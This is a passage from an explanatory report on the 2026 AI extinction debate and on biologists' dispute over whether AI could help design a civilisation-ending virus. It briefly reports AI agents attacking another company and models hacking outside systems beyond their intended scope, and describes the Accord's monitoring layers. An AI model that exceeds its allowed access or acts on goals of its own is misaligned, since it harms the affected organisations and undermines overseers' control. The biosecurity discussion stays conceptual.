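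Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards, which he wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce. He gave no probability of extinction. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

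Coxon was much blunter. In posts on X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". TechSpot (2026) quotes him as saying that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he also admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, though he thought it was doing all it could. He did not confirm Coxon's timeline, since his estimate covers the years to 2036 and Coxon's period ends around 2030.

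The administration responded by citing competition with China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Three days later, a reporter asked Trump whether he was worried about extinction. According to SmarterArticles, Trump said he wasn't, and that he worried about what would happen if America didn't win at AI. He later blamed "very negative forces" for raising the subject, and then called the fear a hoax.

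*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, though it added that progress would "still seem fast". Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that other company heads had joined Amodei. In the replies that SmarterArticles reported, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct, but only Sam Altman committed his company to anything, saying that OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments.

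### Why this resignation reached so many people

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, in which he warned that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million views after two days.

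These numbers measure how often a post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several views. Huamani said Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but the actual number is probably lower. Repeat views affect all three counts, though, and can't explain a gap this large.

Coxon's seniority can't explain the reach of his post either. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had been saying similar things since 2023. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made him more credible, but his post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the interview.

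He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so. He reported his colleagues' fears and didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, although Axios called him a whistleblower.

That may have helped the warning spread, because colleagues could confirm it immediately. Unlike outsiders, Hubinger could check what people at Anthropic believed. So could Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other Anthropic safety researchers who backed Coxon. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Because its head of alignment science agreed in public, Anthropic could hardly present Coxon as a disgruntled employee who had misunderstood the company.

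Hubinger also gave an estimate of the risk, as others had before him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, Musk's of up to 20 percent, and Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate was lower than some of these, but his job is to prevent such a disaster, and he gave the estimate while admitting that his company had no plan for doing so. Axios compares him to a Boeing safety chief who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

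The summer's incidents gave readers something to connect with the warning. The availability heuristic predicts that someone who had read in July that AI agents had attacked another company would find it easier to imagine worse. Lichtenberg attaches more importance to data centres. Polls show that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. Someone angry about an electricity bill may be readier to believe the worst about an AI company, even without fearing extinction. Sharma's warning came just as opinion was turning, and Leike's came long before that.

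Pachocki's essay is a useful comparison because he published it only two days before Coxon resigned. The incidents and the public mood were the same, and Pachocki was far more senior, yet Axios traced the online panic to Coxon's post. The incidents and the data centres may have been necessary for the panic, but they weren't enough on their own. Coxon had resigned, he wrote plainly about people dying, and Hubinger replied to him with a number. A single comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

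The press was also ready for the story. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and industry leaders were talking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Every reply from a politician or company head gave reporters another story. By 12 September, headlines included Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026). A week later, the public radio programme *On the Media* examined the debate itself in WNYC Studios' *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

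Luck probably played a part too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, and so repeat it more. A small early advantage, such as a few large accounts sharing a post, can determine which of several similar warnings spreads widely. Because cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, Coxon's 100 million views don't make him more likely to be right than Sharma, who had 1 million.

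### What Americans told POLITICO

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September. SmarterArticles reports that 17 percent said advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity someday, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this and 26 percent a moderate one, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The margin of error was about 2.2 percentage points.

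The 17 percent are more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose "more than 10 percent" leaves a good chance that everyone survives, so they can't have got their answer from his estimate. Some of them may have been expressing dislike of AI, or thinking of a much longer period, since "someday" has no deadline.

Forty-eight percent of respondents agreed that AI was "good enough" and that its development should be paused, while 31 percent wanted development to carry on. The first option combines two opinions, so a person might choose it out of fear of extinction or because today's chatbots do everything they need. About half thought that the AI leaders giving the warnings believed them, which suggests that many people were unsure or suspected another motive.

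SmarterArticles claims that the events of that week "did move the numbers", but its comparison doesn't establish this. In October 2025 a YouGov survey for Yahoo News found that 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The POLITICO figure is ten points higher, but it includes everyone who saw a "moderate" risk. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent could reasonably call the risk moderate and still say extinction was unlikely. To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before 8 September.

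### What was already under way

Most of what officials did that autumn had begun before Coxon resigned. Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Around the same time, according to the consultancy EY (2026), two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill of more than 250 pages that would have required developers of the most advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents.

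By mid-July, fear of cyberattacks had twice pushed the administration into what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls "improvised regulation," first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Altman visited Congress at the end of that month. According to reporters' notes collected by the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, he said that he had seen a White House framework for AI, that independent federal audits made a lot of sense, and that companies needed to "pace" AI as it became more capable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) was already describing a "historic tipping point" for a pause.

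| Proposal | Before Coxon resigned | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of powerful models | Executive order in June | The Accord adds no legal duties |
| Outside audits | Compulsory in the House draft in June | Voluntary in the Accord |
| Slower development | Employees ask for the tools in July, and Pachocki asks for slowdowns on 6 September | Amodei argues for it, but it is not among the Accord's four layers |
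| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar announce it on 3 September | They unveil the bill on 23 September |

Amodei's essay came four days after the resignation, but he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and gave the rapid progress since the summer as one of his reasons. People don't always know what changed their minds, and the uproar may have affected when he published. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher from the British taskforce, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee on 9 September. The resignation is easier to rule out as a cause of his appointment, because a company is very unlikely to find and appoint a board member overnight.

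Politicians' rhetoric did change quickly. Within about two days, Lichtenberg reports, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". This was notable because Cruz had attacked the safety provisions in President Biden's order two years earlier. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. He looks like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, because his bill was ready before public alarm made people listen to it.

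### What the Accord and the bill would do about extinction

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted on 29 September. There are four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemicals, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
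- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The clause about hacking clearly comes from the summer's incidents. Mascellino connects it to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the whole Accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The clause about alignment comes closest to answering Coxon and Hubinger, because they fear a model that pursues its own goals. But companies already did this kind of monitoring, and Pachocki's essay was largely about how it was getting harder.

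An auditor can check whether a company's controls do what the company intended. If Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, the auditor has no such plan to check. The four layers also do not limit how fast companies may develop AI that improves itself, which was Coxon's main complaint. They would help more with misuse and with present-day models that break into other systems.

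Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The audits and internal controls would not slow the race with China, which probably made them easier for the administration to accept.

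On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term was almost the same as the name of what Sanders and Casar were trying to ban.

Sanders and Casar's bill responds much more directly to the danger of extinction. SmarterArticles describes it as an outright ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on developing the most advanced models, with penalties based on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. A government worried only about today's cyberattacks would have no reason to ban machines that don't exist yet. But they announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned, so his post can't have prompted it. Bessent's objection also applies to the bill, because an American law can't stop a company in China.

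Outsiders have trouble judging what the government is doing. In September a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that members of Congress needed to see it while they were writing their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Dated drafts of that framework and of the Accord would best show whether the September warnings changed either one. If an August draft already contained all four layers, the warnings could have affected only the Accord's timing.

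### Alarm, campaign, publicity or fuss

There is good evidence that the alarm was sincere. Coxon gave up shares that might have been worth a great deal, and Hubinger embarrassed his employer. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report is better evidence of a problem inside a company than anything Coxon disclosed, because the warnings were about something that later happened. But sincere people can be wrong about extinction, and in the same month biologists were disputing one of the ways it was supposed to happen.

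Some of it was also a fairly open campaign. The July statement had more than a thousand signatures, and Altman said that OpenAI had been involved in its "language". There is no evidence that anyone arranged Coxon's resignation, although Trump's remark about "negative forces" suggests something more sinister. Coxon attacked both companies by name, including the one whose chief scientist had just called for slowdowns.

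Others saw the warnings as publicity, a version of the charge that talk of AI doom is advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's reply as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its warnings to investors. That doesn't settle whether the public warnings were marketing, since companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

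In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more useful objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown designed by the leading company could protect its lead even if the company proposed it sincerely.

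Companies' responses to binding rules are better evidence of their position than what their leaders write. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Altman had said in July that he was open to compulsory testing but that the "right version matters a lot", so OpenAI could argue that these were the wrong versions. That argument will be harder to believe if OpenAI also opposes a federal version.

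The episode may also have been a brief fuss. Forlini (2026) complained two days after the resignation that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. SmarterArticles goes further and says that "nothing happened", because people said they feared extinction and went back to using chatbots. Its evidence includes a London protest of about 300 people and a Gallup list of national worries that omitted AI. These date from February and March, so they can't show how people responded in September.

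Amodei did continue to discuss the subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He also argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A bare figure like Hubinger's can give that impression.

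## Biologists on the claim that AI could design a civilisation-ending virus

On 28 August 2026, eleven days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the economics writer Noah Smith published a story in which nearly everyone dies because an AI system does what its user asks. *Here's how we're all going to die* (Smith, 2026) is set in 2029. A 16-year-old whose crush has rejected him decides that humanity doesn't deserve to live. He asks a Chinese chatbot with its safeguards removed for a virus that would wipe people out. The chatbot designs a hundred viruses and finds an unlicensed laboratory to make them, and he releases them in a shopping mall. Five of them work, and they spread so widely before anyone falls ill that vaccines come too late for most people. Drugs reach about 5 percent of humanity in time, and another 5 percent are naturally resistant. The survivors return to a Neolithic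 way of life.

Off the top of his head, Smith gives AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10 percent chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30 percent chance of causing world-changing destruction. Like many p(doom) figures, these estimates have no time frame. They also cover every way terrorists might use AI to cause disease, so a flaw in the story about the teenager wouldn't refute them.

Smith is much less worried about AI systems that act on their own. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he expects that a machine able to control the physical world would understand that it gains more from living peacefully with people than from killing them. The chatbot in his story has no goals of its own and is dangerous because it obeys the teenager, so making AI more faithful to its users would not have saved anyone.

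Several biologists thought Smith was badly wrong, and a few thought he was right to be frightened. Scientists can already test parts of his claim, whereas nobody can run an experiment on superintelligence.

### The steps between a request and a pandemic

After somebody decides to attack, at least five things have to happen before civilisation is in danger.

| Link | What the attacker needs | Main objection |
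|---|---|---|
| Design | An AI system that can specify a virus far worse than any in nature | Nobody has done the experiments that would tell it how |
| Manufacture | Someone able to turn the design into a real virus | This takes skill, equipment and supplies that few people have |
| Testing | A way to find out which designs work, or to manage without knowing | A computer can't predict how a virus will behave in people |
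| Spread | A virus that passes easily between people and kills most of them | Very deadly viruses tend to spread less well |
| Failure of defences | Vaccines, drugs and precautions that come too late | Governments can watch for outbreaks and prepare |

In Smith's scenario, a teenager skips the testing by ordering a hundred viruses. If each had a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be above 99 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be about 1 percent. The danger therefore depends on each virus's chance of working, which nobody has measured for the kind Smith describes. The designs may also all depend on the same mistaken idea about how viruses behave, in which case a hundred attempts would be hardly more likely to succeed than one.

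Smith lists five reasons people give him for staying calm: AI will make vaccines, doomsday viruses don't occur in nature, designing one is extremely hard, terrorists don't have enough laboratory experience, and nobody has done it yet. None of them reassures him. On vaccines, he replies that work starts when people begin to die, and that distributing the COVID vaccines took months even after scientists knew how to make them. That is a good reply to anyone who relies on vaccines alone, but how long the virus spreads before vaccine work starts depends on how soon somebody notices it. In the story this takes two months, and routine monitoring for new infections could shorten that.

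### Wilke's reply

Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI systems for designing proteins. Belshaw quotes Wilke's reply to Smith at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, including Wilke's remark that Smith has no such experience.

Wilke accepts that somebody may one day do harm with a biological agent designed by AI, but he disagrees about the scale of that harm. He writes that a disgruntled teenager could already blow up a busy shopping centre with a fertiliser bomb, and that an attack that killed a few hundred or a few thousand people would be devastating but would not threaten civilisation. He is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is nothing to worry about for at least another few decades.

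Wilke's main reason for doubting the claim is that viruses generally can't be both very deadly and very contagious. Ordinary seasonal flu infects the upper airways and passes easily from person to person. The bird flu H5N1 infects the lower lungs, where it makes people much sicker but doesn't get out as easily. Epidemiologists worry about an H5N1 pandemic, but so far there hasn't been one. Wilke sees no reason to think that AI could produce a virus with the worst features of both, because nobody has done the basic science AI would need. He says that people who expect AI to work this out without long and expensive experiments have moved from science to religion.

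The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina makes a similar argument more cautiously. Her article, reposted by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), compares Ebola with measles. Ebola can kill up to 90 percent of patients but needs close contact to spread, while measles is the most contagious virus known but kills far fewer of the people it infects. She thinks overcoming this trade-off between lethality and contagiousness would be very hard, though not impossible.

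How reassuring the trade-off is depends on why it exists. It exists partly because dead people don't pass on infections, but that does little to rule out Smith's virus, which kills people only after they have had a long time to infect others. Wilke's flu example is a better objection because it concerns where in the body a virus grows, which a delay before symptoms wouldn't change.

Some natural viruses have also come closer than Ebola or measles to being both highly lethal and highly contagious. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The Aztecs had no immunity and were at war with the Spanish, so their case is a poor guide to what smallpox would do in a country with hospitals. Still, it shows that the trade-off is only a tendency and that a virus can be lethal and contagious enough to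 wreck a society.

Wilke thinks the virus that kills the most people would be much milder than the one in Smith's story. He considers COVID-19 close to ideal for this, because it was severe enough to kill many millions but mild enough in most people that they could ignore it and keep spreading it, sometimes without feeling ill. He advises anyone worried about AI-designed viruses to "think COVID, not Ebola", and points out that COVID didn't end civilisation.

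This is a strong argument against Smith's 10 percent, but a weaker one against his 30 percent. A deliberate pandemic as bad as COVID would kill millions and change the lives of nearly everyone else. Wilke doubts that anyone could cause even that with AI. His trade-off can't support this doubt, because COVID showed that such a virus can exist, so he has to rely on the difficulty of designing and making one.

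He also suggests that Smith had a financial motive, since frightening people sells more newsletter subscriptions than advising them to wash their hands. Smith's essay was indeed partly for paying readers. But as with the AI companies' warnings, we can't tell from a motive whether the danger is real.

### From a sequence to a working virus

A virus's genome is a sequence of genetic letters, so an AI system that designs a virus produces a text file. Anselm Levskaya, a senior research engineer at Google who has built machines for making DNA and worked on virus engineering, says that someone then has to make the virus in a laboratory and put it through many rounds of testing to learn whether it reproduces, spreads, gets past the immune system and stays dangerous. IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, includes his comments and those of Eric Xing,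 a computer scientist who heads an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Xing says that anyone who equates a blueprint for a virus with the virus itself is either lying to get attention or ignorant.

That criticism seems too harsh on Smith, whose story does include a laboratory. But he assumes it would pose no obstacle by making it unlicensed and willing to post anything, and Levskaya's point about testing is a stronger objection. Only an outbreak would show whether a virus spreads well among people, so a teenager with a hundred untested samples would be relying almost entirely on the quality of the design.

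Sam Rodriques, who founded a laboratory that builds AI for scientific research, objects for a different reason. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) reproduces a post in which he agrees with David Bellamy, another specialist in AI and virus design. Rodriques says that people are "totally miscalibrated" about dangerous viruses and that the benefits to medicine will be much larger. Those benefits don't make an attack less likely, but they mean that medicine would lose more if research were restricted to prevent one.

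Jason Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, tries to find a position between Smith's and Wilke's. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he criticises "AI doomers" for encouraging extreme remedies such as bombing data centres, and Wilke and Bellamy for encouraging complacency. He says AI tools already let moderately skilled people change what existing viruses do, but can't invent a wholly new virus. He adds that nobody can make a virus without supplies that only certain companies provide.

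He expects the number of people needed to keep falling. In 2022 about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins of a common type worked when scientists made them, and by 2025 about half did. A small team could make real progress on a small budget at the 2025 rate, whereas one person could achieve very little in a year at the 2022 rate. These proteins are mostly useful for medicine, and a protein is much simpler than a virus. But Levskaya's objection is largely about the cost of trial and error, which has been falling quickly for at least one kind of biological design.

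### Viruses that infect bacteria

The best evidence about AI and the design of whole viruses comes from bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. In August 2026 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Science* that AI models trained on DNA had written complete phage genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses, according to Contrary Research's *The World’s First AI-Generated Virus* (2026). A mixture of them killed *E. coli* that had grown resistant to the natural phage the designs were based on. Scientists had designed individual genes before, but a whole genome is much harder to get right because its genes affect each other in complicated ways. Hie said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that his team hadn't added anything to what the model wrote.

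The viruses were less new than some headlines suggested. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that they were more than 90 percent similar to known phages. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with academic training in phages, compares the model to one trained on 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* that, when prompted with the opening line, produces a poem about a man who kills an albatross. The blogger says such a model has learned one poem very well but hasn't shown that it can write poetry. The blogger still asks scientists to stop this kind of work while they are ahead.

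Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who specialises in directing evolution, drew a much more alarming conclusion a few days after the paper came out. In GBH's *Human viruses created by AI* (2026), he called the study one more step towards making endless new variants of the viruses that cause pandemics in people. He fears that nearly every virus that vaccines now control has some variant that could escape people's immunity and spread.

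The blogger's objection doesn't really answer Esvelt. A variant more than 90 percent similar to a familiar virus could still cause a pandemic, just as new COVID variants reinfected people who had already had the disease. But Esvelt still needs evidence that success with phages carries over to human viruses, and the study doesn't provide it. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that scientists would have to run more experiments to learn whether the model does as well with other groups of viruses. Even if it does, designing a virus that works falls far short of designing one worse than anything in nature.

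The phage study makes the first link in Smith's chain somewhat more plausible for close relatives of known viruses, but it provides almost no evidence about the other four. Experts made and tested the phages in a well-equipped university laboratory, and their tests on bacteria in a dish did not involve hospitals or public health agencies.

### A chatbot that beat the virologists and novices who got no help

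Two tests of AI from around the same time seem to disagree about whether chatbots can help an amateur in the laboratory.

In spring 2025 SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions describe laboratory work that has gone wrong and ask how to fix it. SecureBio wrote them to test practical knowledge that scientists usually gain over years of lab work, and they stump expert virologists with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of the experts. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the result had shocked his team. He now suspects that people call this knowledge "tacit" mainly because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in their heads, whereas a language model doesn't.

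In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run with the nonprofit Active Site. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five biology tasks. Some could use a leading AI model from mid-2025, and the others had the internet without AI. Only 5 to 7 percent of each group finished the three core tasks. The AI model made no significant difference, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource, as Transformer reports.

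Both results can be true. Someone answering a virology question is given a clear description of the problem, while a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong or know how to describe it. In exercises run by Google and Anthropic, AI models generally made experts faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and giving poor strategic advice. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which good advice alone cannot provide.

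The trial gives Wilke's side real support, because it measured what people did in a laboratory, which a quiz can't. But it was too small to show that AI gives no help at all. If the two groups were about the same size, only four or five people in each completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had doubled the true success rate, though it would have detected something like a tripling.

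The models it tested were also well over a year old by December 2026, and its participants were all beginners. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist with a doctorate. A trial of how much AI helps people like that would be more informative but harder to run safely.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these cases weren't evidence of an imminent threat, but of serious research linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely get round its controls. The teenager may therefore be the least realistic of the attackers considered in this debate. States already have laboratories and trained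 staff, so evidence that beginners fail in laboratories doesn't rule out a state programme.

David Relman, a microbiologist who advises the American government on biosecurity, tested a chatbot for a major AI company and found its "level of deviousness and cunning" chilling, according to Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026). He is well qualified to judge whether its suggestions made biological sense. But one conversation can't show how often the chatbot gives useful answers or whether anyone could carry them out.

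### Why biological attacks are rare

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI asked people with decades of laboratory experience why there have been so few biological attacks, a question that most discussions of AI leave out. By her count, terrorists have carried out only one fatal biological attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

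The practitioners told her that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or choose when it strikes, and can't protect his own side without a vaccination campaign that would reveal the plan. Nearly anyone with a practical goal would do better with a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack. AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but it makes bombs and cyberattacks easier too, so it hasn't yet given attackers much reason to switch.

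This is reassuring about most terrorists and armies, but less so about Smith's teenager. He has no practical goal, so a weapon that can't be aimed is ideal for him. There are probably very few people like him, and even fewer have the necessary skills. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and related sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

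The Soviet Union is a harder case for the practitioners. *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (Esvelt, 2026) describes a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of researchers over several decades. They developed a form of smallpox for use in war even though it would probably have reached their own people, and the programme continued after the government signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. So a powerful state was once willing to build a weapon it couldn't control, but it needed a very large workforce to do so. The Soviet example would be much more worrying if AI could replace most of those people, which Wilke and Levskaya doubt.

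Even practitioners disagree widely about how many people could attempt this today. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and perhaps one and a half to three times as many with private companies included, while the other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one stage of the laboratory work is and whether colleagues would notice. A difference of more than a hundredfold is a reason to be cautious about precise estimates, including Smith's 10 percent.

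### Esvelt's argument from silence

On 16 September, a week after Coxon's resignation, Esvelt answered Rodriques and other sceptics in a long post, which Smith and Naam reproduce in part. He wrote that he wished the sceptics were right and that he had "wasted years building defenses". But he argued that the fact that a scientist can't see how to build a civilisation-threatening weapon doesn't show that nobody can, "especially if anyone cautious would stay silent".

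He illustrated the post with a picture of Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard. In 1933 Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of practical atomic energy, and he then conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. He later tried to keep the knowledge from people who might misuse it. Someone reading the physics journals might have taken the resulting lack of papers on the subject as a sign that Rutherford was right.

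Esvelt is right that silence proves little when experts have good reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has already found a workable design. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 2 percent if people who found one would reveal it nine times out of ten, but only to about 18 percent if they would keep quiet nine times out of ten.

But her estimate never rises above 20 percent. Silence can't be evidence for the danger, however good the reasons for secrecy, so she still needs another basis for her initial estimate. The Szilard story doesn't provide one, because one famous case of a sceptic being wrong doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong. The argument would also protect a mistaken fear as effectively as a justified one. If a scientist believed in a design that would never work and kept it secret for safety, nobody could correct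 the mistake.

Olvera also says that the people who understand these risks best aren't writing about them in public, but she concludes that the public is too worried. Most of these experts work in laboratories, government agencies and national security, she says, which leaves the public discussion to advocacy groups with reasons to emphasise the worst case. She and Esvelt may have different experts in mind. Somebody with security clearance could compare what both groups say in private and report whether they sound worried, without publishing any details.

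Esvelt also gave positive reasons for concern. He wrote that anyone with a credible design for certain viruses could make the real virus within weeks to months. Most designs would fail, as most projects in biology do, but he worries about what happens when there are "enough potential shots on goal". This contradicts the sceptics more directly than his argument about silence does. Levskaya thinks turning a design into a dangerous virus takes testing, while Esvelt thinks enough attempts could make up for a lack of testing. Whether they could depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed, which the public tests don't show.

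Esvelt also rejects the hope that medicine will cope. He argues that defences which usually work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and plan around them. He is probably right that an attacker would try. Wilke would reply that knowing how a defence works is different from having a virus that defeats it and still spreads, which again would require the missing experiments.

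### What Smith answered in December

By the autumn the main participants had settled into fairly stable positions.

| | Could AI help end civilisation with a virus? | How soon? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Yes, with about a 10 percent chance | No deadline, though his story is set in 2029 | Strengthen defences and stop anyone from making such weapons |
| Esvelt | No scientist should casually rule it out | A credible design could become a virus within months | Prepare, and don't count on vaccines alone |
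| Kaelber | No, but it can make known viruses more dangerous | Some AI tools already help | Get better at stopping pandemics of known viruses |
| Wilke | Virtually impossible | Not for a few decades, even for an attack killing millions | Pay for public health and basic research |

Smith and the writer Ramez Naam replied in a post on 4 December that the biologists' doubts are little consolation, because experts in other fields have repeatedly underestimated AI. The mathematician Terence Tao, for instance, predicted in October that AI would need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved it within weeks. Smith and Naam admit that biology isn't mathematics, and write that if it were, doomsday pathogens would already exist and everyone would be dead.

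That admission matters more than they acknowledge. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try millions of ideas without anyone running an experiment. Nobody can check a virus that way. Wilke's complaint was that AI lacks the results of experiments nobody has done, not that it lacks intelligence. More intelligent models will help only if they can do without those experiments or get somebody to run them.

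Smith has better evidence in an OpenAI paper from November. It reports that the company's GPT-6 models can design new proteins without specialised biology software, and that scientists then made and tested these proteins successfully. This weakens an argument Kaelber made in October, that slowing the most advanced chatbots probably wouldn't prevent biological threats as it might prevent cyberattacks, because biologists rely on other kinds of AI to design things. If general-purpose chatbots become good at such work, safeguards on them will matter more. However, proteins are much simpler than viruses, and OpenAI's result doesn't show that a model can predict how an infection would spread through a city.

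The most persuasive part of Smith and Naam's reply is about timing. They argue that people should ask what AI will be able to do by the time good defences are in place, not what it can do today. This differs from the August claim and is easier to defend. Wilke himself expects safety from an attack killing millions only for "another few decades". If it takes ten or fifteen years to fit better ventilation in public buildings and set up worldwide monitoring for new diseases, even someone who shares his view of the science has a reason to start soon.

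Harvard's Belfer Center considers easier access to knowledge the most immediate danger and AI-assisted design the most serious one in the long term. Wilke's view could therefore be correct for 2026 but no longer hold by 2046.

### Acting without agreement

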